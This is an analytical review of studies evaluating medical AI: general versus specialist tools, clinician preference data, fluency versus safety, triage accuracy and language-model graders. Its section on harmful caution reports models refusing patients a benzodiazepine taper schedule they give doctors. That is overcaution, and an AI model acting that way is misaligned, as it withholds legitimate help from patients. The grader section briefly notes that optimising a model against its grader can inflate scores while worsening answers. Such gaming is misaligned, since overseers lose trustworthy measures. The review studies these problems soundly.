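In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a comparison of general models and specialised medical tools in Nature Medicine. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI version of a widely used clinical reference. According to heise online's *Medicine*, Gemini scored 97.4% on MedQA, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On HealthBench, the general models scored between 77.0 and 88.0 out of 100, while the two medical tools scored 62.6 and 61.3.

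Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the team added 100 real questions from physicians after reviewers criticised the benchmarks. Twelve blinded US physicians rated the answers, with three physicians per answer, for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety on a scale from 1 to 4. The general models won again. In The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* (2026), the oncologist Ido Wolf says physicians rated the general models higher for accuracy, completeness and clarity, but doesn't mention safety.

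Feng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion within weeks. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. The difference was close to zero for Claude and Gemini, and −21.1 points for GPT-5.5.

| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | Clinicians' queries to an institutional ChatGPT | Physicians' queries to OpenEvidence |
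| Raters | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Specialty matched to question | Not reported | Yes |
| Task | Score each answer alone | Choose between two answers |
| Winner | General models | OpenEvidence |

Both studies hid the names from the raters, so open favouritism towards a brand is unlikely to explain the conflict. The origin of the questions is a better explanation. In each study, clinicians had originally sent the questions to a product on the winning side. Doctors probably ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different things, and a company improves its product on the questions it receives. When Feng and colleagues used HealthBench questions instead, OpenEvidence's margin on accuracy fell from 24.7 to 14.1 points. This drop is consistent with products doing better on questions from their own users, but OpenEvidence still won, so the origin of the questions can't be the whole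 explanation. The model versions, raters and tasks also differed between the studies.

Some objections to the Nature Medicine study are stronger than others. OpenEvidence complained that the general models might have seen the benchmark questions in training. This is a serious problem for MedQA and HealthBench but doesn't affect the 100 new questions, which two outside researchers, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, considered the most convincing part. Ghassemi also thought that the physicians' ratings would favour general models because they are more fluent, a bias that hiding the models' names would not remove. UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. Others can't reproduce the sample because the team published only some of the questions.

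OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company said it had refused the team's request for access to its system to power a competing in-house tool. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by its results.

The rival study also has a conflict of interest. Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Just over half of those 149 had OpenEvidence accounts. Agreement between physicians was modest. Two physicians who judged the same pair gave scores within one point of each other on a five-point scale about three-quarters of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.23 to 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on the fifth, verifiability.

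### Whether to show the citations

Blinding can also hide features that raters need, because a text-only comparison in a uniform display removes a tool's references and layout. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician whom Spichak interviewed, prefers OpenEvidence partly for its references and layout, and clinicians who use the tool can open the references themselves.

Hiding citations also makes some criteria hard to judge. In the main analysis by Feng and colleagues, physicians had to say which answer had the more authoritative sources and which was easier to verify, without seeing any citations. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was on source quality. The physicians may have relied on guidelines named in the text, or on their general impression of the answer. Their very low agreement on verifiability suggests that they had little basis for judging it. Physicians who saw the citations gave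 broadly similar results, so hiding them doesn't seem to have changed which system won.

Showing citations is useful only if raters check them, and there is little sign that they do. In the study by Ben Shitrit and colleagues, about 65% of GPT-o1's citations referred to works that don't exist, whereas all of OpenEvidence's were real. Yet the physicians were about equally satisfied with both, and their satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to citation quality. One likely reason is time, since the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study took a median of 127 seconds per comparison, barely enough to read two answers and fill in five ratings.

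A list of references that nobody opens is a surface feature, like bold text, and can make a bad answer look well supported. It is safer to have someone other than the raters check whether each reference exists and is relevant. In Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study, two researchers did this independently for a tenth of the references and agreed on relevance with a kappa of 0.91, far higher than clinicians usually reach on the quality of an answer. A hospital choosing a product will still want ratings from clinicians who can see the references, since its staff will see them too. Randomly assigning raters to see the citations or not, as Feng and colleagues did, provides those ratings and also shows how much the citations change them.

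## Do experts prefer fluent but unsafe answers to cautious ones?

Length, neat headings, a confident tone and references that nobody opens can all make a bad answer look good, so some researchers worry that experts favour fluent but unsafe answers over cautious ones. Elhassan and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view, using the votes and scores from MOOVE.

Experts might prefer a fluent but unsafe answer for two reasons. A clinician might notice that answer A recommends ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, but vote for it anyway because it is thorough and kind. Or A's confident tone might keep the clinician from noticing the ibuprofen. Researchers can detect the first problem by comparing clinicians' votes with the safety scores the same clinicians gave. This comparison can't detect the second problem, because a clinician who overlooks the danger will also score A as harmless.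 The first problem appears to be rare in the MOOVE data. The evidence for the second is stronger, but most of it comes from people without medical training.

### Votes and scores from the same clinician

By the time of the study, at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries had cast the 26,804 blinded votes and given over 376,000 rubric ratings on MOOVE. The 9,236 questions covered 76 specialties and had a median length of 46 words. About 42% were case descriptions. For 5,168 of the votes, the data included the clinician's scores for both answers and the other features the analysis needed.

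Elhassan and colleagues calculate two rates from these votes. The *contradiction rate* is the share of votes in which the clinician scored the chosen answer lower than the rejected one. The *non-informativeness rate* is the share in which the chosen answer scored the same or lower. The last two columns below follow from these rates.

| Criterion | Contradiction rate | Non-informativeness rate | Chosen answer scored higher | Chosen answer scored higher, ties excluded |
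|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 61.0% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% | 54.7% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 58.5% | 96% |

The paper emphasises the non-informativeness rates and reports that in 19.8% of votes the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the four criteria. But most of these cases are ties, which are a problem only when both answers are dangerous. If both are harmless, patients lose nothing when experts choose the clearer one. The rates don't show how often both answers were dangerous.

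When the clinician saw a difference in harmlessness, the safer answer won about 93% of the time. This is strong evidence against the idea that clinicians knowingly choose fluency over safety. The exceptions, about 206 of 5,162 votes, could still matter. The contradiction rate counts a drop from +2 to +1 the same as a drop from +2 to −2, so it doesn't show how many of those votes went to an answer the clinician considered dangerous. A more direct test would count how often the failing answer won in pairs where one answer failed and the other passed.

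The 93% is probably also too high, because the same clinician both voted and scored. A clinician who has just voted for an answer may score it generously to be consistent, and a halo effect would also bring the votes and scores closer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found a similar effect among online crowdworkers. One group checked answers for specific errors before giving each an overall score, while another gave only an overall score. For almost every type of error, the first group's overall scores correlated more closely with the errors. On MOOVE, researchers could measure the effect by having one clinician vote and another score the same two answers.

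### What predicts a vote

Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features of the answers best predict the votes. They fitted a logistic regression, which uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model, to three groups of features in turn. The first group was the difference between the two answers' scores for accuracy and harmlessness. The second was the difference in length, clarity and completeness, which the paper calls surface features. The third was whether an answer refused to help or *escalated*, meaning it sent the user to more urgent care.

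They measured how well each group predicted the votes with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model ÷ log-likelihood of a model without the features)

Here, a model without the features gives each answer a 50% chance. The pseudo-R² is 0 if the features do not improve on that and 1 if they predict every vote with certainty. The last column converts each pseudo-R² into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the fitted model gave to the clinician's actual choice.

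| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The paper concludes that surface features outweigh safety in clinicians' votes, but the difference is small and the two groups of features overlap heavily. All the features together reach a pseudo-R² of 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the pseudo-R² by only 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by 0.14. The two groups share the remaining 0.41 or so, because answers with high scores for accuracy also tend to have high scores for clarity and completeness. The regressions can't show which of these qualities the clinicians were responding to.

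The label "surface" is also misleading, because length is the only presentation feature in the group that a computer can count. Clinicians have to judge clarity and completeness, and completeness can also affect safety, because omissions can cause serious harm. If the analysis had grouped completeness with accuracy and harmlessness, safety might well have come out ahead. Reporting length separately would be more informative than either grouping.

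The surface group also predicted votes better in all six sets of comparisons that the paper reports separately. Its share of the explained variation ranged from 54% in internal medicine to 66% in urology. Elhassan and colleagues take this to mean that expertise doesn't protect raters from a "fluency trap". The study can't establish this, because it had no lay raters to compare with the clinicians.

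The tiny pseudo-R² for refusal and escalation is weak evidence about whether clinicians dislike caution, because few answers refused or escalated. By one of the study's counts, about 1.5% of answers refused and 1.3% escalated, so at most about 6% of pairs could have differed in either respect. Even if every clinician had always voted against the more cautious answer, the pseudo-R² could not have exceeded 0.06. The actual value is much lower, which suggests that votes in those few pairs were fairly evenly split. But some refusals were probably sensible and others unhelpful, and clinicians' reactions to them could have cancelled out.

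An answer can also be cautious without refusing, as answer B is when it asks about bleeding. The scores for handling uncertainty better show how clinicians regard such answers. When two answers differed on this score, clinicians preferred the higher-scoring one 93% of the time.

### Preference rank and failure rate

The paper's most prominent evidence compares whole models. The table below shows Bradley–Terry scores from the votes and failure rates (the share of ratings at −1 or lower) for 12 of the 13 models.

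| Model | Preference score | Mean harmlessness | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.92 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 1.16 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 0.87 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 0.73 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 0.74 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
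| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 1.05 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 0.58 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 0.93 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 1.19 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 0.83 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues point out that the clinicians' favourite, GPT-OSS, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for "a more conservative model", Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second. Their scores have overlapping confidence intervals, and the gap of 0.09 implies that GPT-OSS would win only 52% of votes against Gemini. The example is a good reason to publish failure rates, because two almost equally popular models failed at very different rates. But it doesn't show that clinicians chose a riskier model over a cautious one. The third-placed model, DeepSeek-Chat, had the lowest harmlessness failure rate of all.

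The paper also reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference rank and harmlessness failure rate. If rank 1 is the most preferred model, this would mean that preferred models fail more often. But the correlation calculated from the table is close to zero (0.11, or 0.06 if failure rates are also converted to ranks). With 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. The table therefore provides no evidence that clinicians prefer riskier models, or that the models they prefer are safer.

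Even a precise correlation would be hard to interpret, because the models faced different tasks. Five of them also had to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Accuracy failures occurred in 86.9% of answers about ECGs, compared with 2.9% of those about reproductive health. All five models have accuracy failure rates above 26%, while none of the other seven exceeds 18.4%. A model's failure rate therefore depends heavily on which questions it received. Votes are less affected because they compare answers to the same question. The paper acknowledges that its table is not a fair comparison of the models' safety, but the difference in tasks also undermines the correlation.

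The two accuracy failure rates of 0.0% are probably based on very few ratings. For Llama 3.3, the confidence interval for mean accuracy runs from 1.01 to 2.32, although the scale stops at 2. According to the text, some of the most preferred models had negative mean scores for harmlessness and accuracy, but the only negative mean in the table is −0.09, for the accuracy of Qwen-VL Max, which came ninth.

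### Length

Winning answers on MOOVE were longer than losing ones, which Elhassan and colleagues call a verbosity bias. A verbosity bias would mean that clinicians prefer the longer of two equally good answers, and comparing only the lengths of winning and losing answers can't show that. Winning answers were also longer on MedArena, but Wu and colleagues found no significant effect of length there after controlling for other features.

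They also split the data by length and compared failure rates.

| | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Long questions | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Short answers | 22.6% | 24.1% |
| Long answers | 49.7% | 49.6% |

If these figures are right, clinicians preferred the kind of answer that failed twice as often. But the harmlessness rates don't match the model table, where no model fails in more than 18.0% of ratings, so an average over those models can't reach 22%, let alone 50%. The model missing from the table could explain the gap only if it supplied a large share of the answers and almost always failed. The refusal and escalation rates are also inconsistent. Escalation occurs in 1.1% to 1.4% of answers when the data are split by question length, but in 5.1% to 7.5% when split by answer length.

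The two splits may use different subsets or count failures differently, so the sizes of these effects aren't reliable. Models plausibly fail more often on long questions, which tend to describe more complicated patients. Long questions probably also draw longer answers, and this alone could make long answers look more dangerous.

Clinicians' preferences were more closely related to quality among short answers than among long ones. For short answers, preference for a model had a correlation of 0.62 with its accuracy and 0.25 with its harmlessness. For long answers, the correlations were 0.01 with accuracy and −0.14 with harmlessness. The paper describes the link between preference and quality as negative in both length groups, which these figures don't support. Long answers may well be harder to judge, since a clinician in a hurry could miss one bad sentence among thirty, but a handful of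 models is too few to establish this.

### The safety-adjusted ranking

To make the ranking favor safer models, Elhassan and colleagues change some votes before fitting the Bradley–Terry model. If a clinician voted for one answer but scored the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, they switch the vote to the other answer. On the warfarin question, a vote for answer A from a clinician who scored B as safer would count as a vote for B. They report that this moved several of the more conservative models up the ranking.

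The method has some appeal because it uses the clinicians' own scores and leaves most votes unchanged. Based on the contradiction rates, it would change between 4.0% and 6.1% of the votes with full scores. If such a small change reorders the models, many of them were probably close together already.

The rule can also make a ranking less safe. Suppose the chosen answer scores +2 for accuracy and +1 for harmlessness, and the rejected one scores −1 and +2. The rule gives the vote to the rejected answer because it is one point better on harmlessness, even though it fails on accuracy. And the rule does nothing when both answers are equally dangerous, because one of them still wins. So a model could come first by giving dangerous answers that are slightly better than its rivals'. It would be simpler to leave the votes unchanged, publish each model's failure rate on a common set of questions next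 to its rank, and exclude any model whose failure rate exceeds a limit set in advance.

### Errors that raters don't notice

The MOOVE scores can't show how often clinicians missed an error because the answer was fluent, since nobody checked the answers independently. The clearest older evidence that this can happen comes from Hosking and colleagues, who told models to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and hid these instructions from the raters. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 1,500 answers, and the three researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves.

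| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found factual errors | Researchers found factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, but the crowdworkers found the fewest there, despite instructions to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. Answers that raters considered more assertive also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68.

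The experiment gives reason to worry about tone, but it doesn't show how clinicians behave. The raters had no special knowledge of the topics, and the researchers, who knew what they were testing, checked only about 60 answers for each instruction. The 2023 models are also long out of date. The cautious answers may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Some also deserved their low quality scores. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious answer contained a disclaimer about limited knowledge of the drink and a recipe for ordinary gin.

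*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, published in the medical journal NEJM AI in 2025, used 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer the public. Four physicians sorted GPT-3's answers by accuracy, and about 100 lay readers then rated a selection without knowing the source.

| | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
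| Readers considered the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Ease of reading may partly explain why readers trusted the inaccurate AI answers, since they found both accurate and inaccurate AI answers much easier to understand than the doctors' answers. Length can't explain it, because the inaccurate answers averaged 40 words and the doctors' averaged 47. However, an answer counted as inaccurate even if all four physicians said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate, so following an "inaccurate" answer would not always have been dangerous.

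Physicians also rated the answers. Six who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors', while three who did know rated GPT-3's as clearly less accurate. The three may have been prejudiced against AI, or may have read its answers more critically and found real errors. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it had no independent list of errors and the two groups were different people.

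Lay readers still have difficulty spotting errors with newer tools. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about medicine, maths and gardening, shown with various indicators of the chatbot's confidence. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation.

Doctors can spot far more errors than lay readers, but they don't always act on them. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors answered patients' questions by writing from scratch, by editing a model's draft, or by telling the model what to change. Most made few edits to the drafts, and some said they often left an answer alone if it was "not completely wrong", even when they would have given different advice themselves. Raters judged the edited answers significantly more harmful than those revised by instructing the model. The doctors also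 cut the drafts from an average of 356 characters to 264, which doesn't suggest that they prefer longer answers in general, although they may want shorter answers for patients than for colleagues.

### Cautious and confident wording

A direct test of whether experts prefer fluent but unsafe answers to cautious ones would show clinicians cautious and confident versions of the same medical advice, with an error in half of the pairs. Most available experiments test something slightly different.

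Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score more than any other error, including a factual mistake. So lay raters penalize the most extreme form of caution, at least on ordinary tasks, where a refusal is rarely a good answer. Refusals are also easier to notice than factual mistakes.

Milder expressions of doubt seem to make people more careful. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made users less likely to rely on an AI's wrong answers and more likely to check the information. If raters favour convincing answers, these phrases could lose a model votes even though they help users avoid relying on its mistakes.

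*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an experiment closer to clinical practice, in which participants made breast cancer diagnoses with the help of an AI that was right about 80% of the time and displayed its confidence. When the AI displayed low confidence, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and took longer to decide. High confidence had no significant effect on trust or agreement, but slightly lowered diagnostic performance. The paper suggests that people may have relied too much on the AI when it seemed confident. The effect of low confidence on performance was too uncertain to show whether the extra time helped. A confidence score also differs from cautious wording, because a reader can ignore a number more easily than a sentence saying the diagnosis is in doubt.

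Experts can also reject fluent machine-written text. The three evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* nearly always preferred physicians' advice on drug treatment to a chatbot's. But two of the three also thought the physicians' answers were better written, so the study can't show which answers they would have preferred if the chatbot's had been more fluent.

### When caution does harm

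The claim also assumes that the cautious answer is the safe one. This is true of the warfarin question, but an answer can also be cautious by saying very little, and what it leaves out can harm a patient.

The NOHARM study counts both omissions and dangerous advice as errors. Its physicians rated possible actions instead of models' answers, so a fluent answer could not sway them. Wu and colleagues found that nearly all the models did worse at including appropriate actions than at avoiding inappropriate ones. A prompt that encouraged completeness improved the general models. Since most of the severe errors were omissions, a rating system that rewards models for saying less could easily make them more dangerous.

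The share of omissions may be somewhat too high, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it. Many of the missing actions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might take for granted. But an action counted as a severe error only if all three physicians rated it as severe, so not all the omissions were trivial.

In a randomised part of the study, 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans with and without AI. Their plans were better with GPT-5.4, but they also often left out appropriate recommendations the model had made. This makes it less certain that clinicians would notice the same kind of omission when rating an answer.

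*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests for omissions caused by excessive caution. In one of its 60 scenarios, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, the family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and ten days of tablets are left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule to reduce the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give one in all five attempts. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, it provided a schedule every time.

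To see whether this was a pattern, Gringras wrote 22 such pairs of scenarios and listed the actions a good answer should include. In the eight pairs graded in most detail, five models gave doctors 82.0% of the actions likely to trigger a model's safety training, but gave patients only 68.9%. For other actions the difference was small (72.9% for doctors and 71.2% for patients). This suggests that the models often had the information and withheld it from patients. The wording and some clinical details also differed between the two versions, so the patient's lack of credentials may not be the only cause.

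How much harm the withholding would cause is less clear. In the alprazolam case, Claude warned the patient not to stop suddenly, listed the signs of an emergency, and suggested several ways to get a temporary prescription. The benchmark's reference answer says that ten days is too short for a safe reduction, so many clinicians might prefer the refusal to a schedule that the patient would follow alone. The scores from the benchmark's two model graders also differed. Of 551 answers that one grader marked as harmful by omission, the other gave 477 (86.6%) a score of zero. The second grader's rubric was lenient towards refusals that direct users to help they can get. Two physicians who used that rubric agreed with the grader about as well as with each other, so the two graders' scores probably differ mostly over how far a referral makes up for withheld advice.

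Excessive caution can also alarm people. *Position* (2025), a paper opposing "over-alignment" in health advice, argues that overcautious answers may be especially harmful to people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. A warning that seems harmless to a clinician might lead such a person to seek reassurance repeatedly. The paper relies mainly on arguments and a small set of test questions, so it doesn't show how often this harm occurs.

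Unnecessary trips to hospital are easier to count. Studies of *triage*, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, distinguish *over-triage*, which sends people to more urgent care than they need, from *under-triage*, which sends them to less urgent care than they need. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found over-triage rates of 8% to 29% and under-triage rates of 2% to 17%. In one of the reviewed studies, 60% of the over-triaged users intended to follow the advice. Over-triage is usually less dangerous for the individual, but it wastes time and money and fills emergency departments.

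Under-triage can be much more common with difficult cases. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also did poorly with patients who didn't need urgent care. Making the tool more cautious across the board would have reduced under-triage but increased over-triage.

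A better model can reduce both. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* asked three models questions about breathing problems and collected 150 answers from each.

| Model | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |

The differences in over-triage could easily be due to chance, but ChatGPT-5.5 clearly didn't achieve its low rate of under-triage by sending everyone to hospital. Raters who reward caution alone would miss this kind of improvement. A rubric can capture it by scoring dangerous advice, dangerous omissions and needless alarm separately.

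## Can a language model take over the grading?

Scoring dangerous advice, omissions and needless alarm separately takes many judgements per answer. Testing one model on all of HealthBench takes 48,562 decisions, one for each criterion. At ten seconds per decision, a physician would need about 135 hours for each model. Most large rubric benchmarks therefore rely on model graders, which are much cheaper. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) paid less than $1,000 per tested model for three graders to score the answers on 13 open-ended benchmarks.

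Model graders come close to individual physicians when they check for a specific fact or compare a short answer with a reference. They are much less reliable at detecting omissions. If developers train a model to raise its grader's scores, the scores can go up while the answers get worse.

### How researchers test a grader

For each criterion, a program gives the grading model the patient's question, the answer and the criterion. The model outputs yes if the answer meets the criterion and no if it doesn't, and the program adds up the points as it would for a physician's judgements.

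Researchers test a grader by running it on answers that physicians have already labelled. HealthBench includes a set for this purpose, the same 60,896 labels that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. Researchers report agreement as an F1 score, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and falls when the grader credits criteria that physicians rejected or rejects criteria that they credited. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports F1 scores against the physicians' labels of 0.71 for GPT-4.1, 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.65 for the average physician. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matches the physicians on emergency referrals (0.65) but scores lower on a group of criteria called "complex responses" (0.45 against 0.57), so an overall score can hide weaker agreement on some criteria.

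These results hold only for the prompt the researchers tested. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a grader for medical education that marked leniently until its prompt included explicit instructions to mark more strictly.

### Ten physicians and nine graders

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, July 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of model graders with physicians. It used 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Each question was a sentence with one gap, and five models filled in the gaps, producing 19,000 answers.

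Ten physicians marked the models' answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. They could see the flashcard's answer and didn't confer. All ten rated the same 200 questions. Two physicians rated each remaining question, and the tenth physician added a vote when those two disagreed. The five models got between 17.8% and 66.0% of the questions right. These rates are low partly because the researchers chose mostly questions on which no model had reproduced the flashcard's answer word for word.

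On the 200 shared questions, pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of answers, with an average kappa of 0.61. Agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one colleague, so to set a fair standard for the model graders, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. This gave a kappa of 0.71. They then had nine models, including the five that had answered the questions, grade the answers under the same rules.

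| Grader | Kappa with the physicians' majority | Share of answers on which it abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Average physician | 0.71 | 2.7% (easiest questions) to 13.7% (hardest) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.62 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.56 | 0.51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.11% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.54 | 0.15% |
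| Qwen3-4B | 0.44 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 6.4% |

(The physicians' abstention rates are medians.)

The best grader agreed with the majority about as well as a typical physician did, though its interval (0.62 to 0.75) is also consistent with a noticeable gap. Combining five graders by majority vote raised kappa by only 0.001, even though the researchers had picked the best combination on the same 200 questions.

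The graders differed most from the physicians in their abstentions. Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, but the two best graders never abstained. The two weakest graders abstained most, and their abstentions had little to do with difficulty. A hospital therefore could not rely on these graders to identify doubtful cases to send to a doctor.

The study also tested for self-preference. Four of the five answering models marked their own answers correct more often than graders from other model families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct less often, by 4.4 points. Graders also favoured related models in five of six such pairings, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

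These figures don't isolate self-preference, because the analysis doesn't subtract each grader's general leniency. A grader that marked every model generously would also seem to favour itself. A model may also mark its own wrong answer correct because it makes the same mistake twice, without any preference for its own style. Whatever the cause, a bias of this size in a grader related to one of the two best answering models could have reversed their order, because they were 9.4 points apart.

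The graders were mostly small, cheap models on minimal reasoning settings, and stronger ones might do better. On a general, non-medical test in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4. But the German task was much easier to grade than, for example, a page of advice to a patient on warfarin, because the answers were single words or short terms and the grader had a reference answer.

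### Agreeing with experts who disagree

MedHELM tested graders on longer texts. Bedi and colleagues used a "jury" of three models and compared its average scores with clinicians' ratings. The jury's intraclass correlation (ICC) with the clinicians was 0.47, while the average ICC between clinicians was 0.43. They concluded that the jury was a valid substitute for clinician raters.

The evidence for this is thin. The comparison used only 56 texts, and the intervals run from 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury and from 0.30 to 0.59 for the clinicians. The jury did worse than the clinicians on clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46) and better on answers to medical questions (0.63 against 0.52). BERTScore, a program that measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference text, reached 0.44 overall. By the same reasoning, it could also replace a clinician, although it doesn't check whether the advice is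 safe. The researchers also put every rater's scores on a common scale before calculating the ICC. This removes differences in strictness, so the ICC can't show whether the jury would fail as many answers as the clinicians.

Even a precise result would not have shown whether the grader's verdicts were right, because a grader can agree with clinicians by sharing their mistakes. Suppose that 60% of clinicians overlook the ibuprofen in a well-written answer and pass it, while 40% notice it. Two clinicians chosen at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A grader that always overlooks the ibuprofen will agree with a clinician 60% of the time, more often than clinicians agree with each other, while one that always notices it will agree only 40% of the time. To find out whether a grader's verdicts are right, researchers need answers with known errors or some other independent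 check.

A model can also reach the same verdict as a clinician for a different reason. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find answers that omitted something important for a patient's safety. In one case, the clinician marked an answer incomplete because it didn't warn about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the model marked it incomplete because it lacked information about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Only 24.6% of the shared "incomplete" verdicts were based fully on the same omissions.

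The graders' verdicts were also poor. DeLucia and colleagues measured them by AUC, the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen incomplete answer worse than a randomly chosen complete one. Guessing gives 0.5. On 540 answers about prenatal care and young people's mental health, the graders scored between 0.49 and 0.56. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. Detailed checklists and worked examples made the graders flag more answers but didn't help them tell incomplete answers from complete ones.

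On a second dataset, drawn from HealthBench, the AUC reached 0.66, but GPT-4.1 had produced the "clinician" verdicts by applying the physicians' criteria, so that result partly compares models with each other. The study also used Llama 3.3, GPT-5 Mini and a medical model derived from Llama, all well behind the best current models. Still, omissions caused most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study, so a grader needs to pass this kind of test before anyone uses it to measure safety.

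### Length, position and self-preference

Researchers who use language models as graders in healthcare seldom check them for bias. Of 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), only 13 tested for any bias. Three of them tested whether the order of the answers mattered, two whether the grader favoured its own answers, and one whether it favoured long ones.

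Language models' bias towards longer answers seems to have declined. *Reliability without Validity* found almost none in 21 recent graders on a general test. In medicine, *MedKIT* (2026) found no link between length and a grader's scores after controlling for whether the answer was correct. But the result depends on the grader and the test. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) used non-medical answers padded with filler, three of five models clearly preferred the padded version, while Claude tended to prefer the shorter one. Removing this bias also wouldn't remove the advantage that rubrics give to longer answers.

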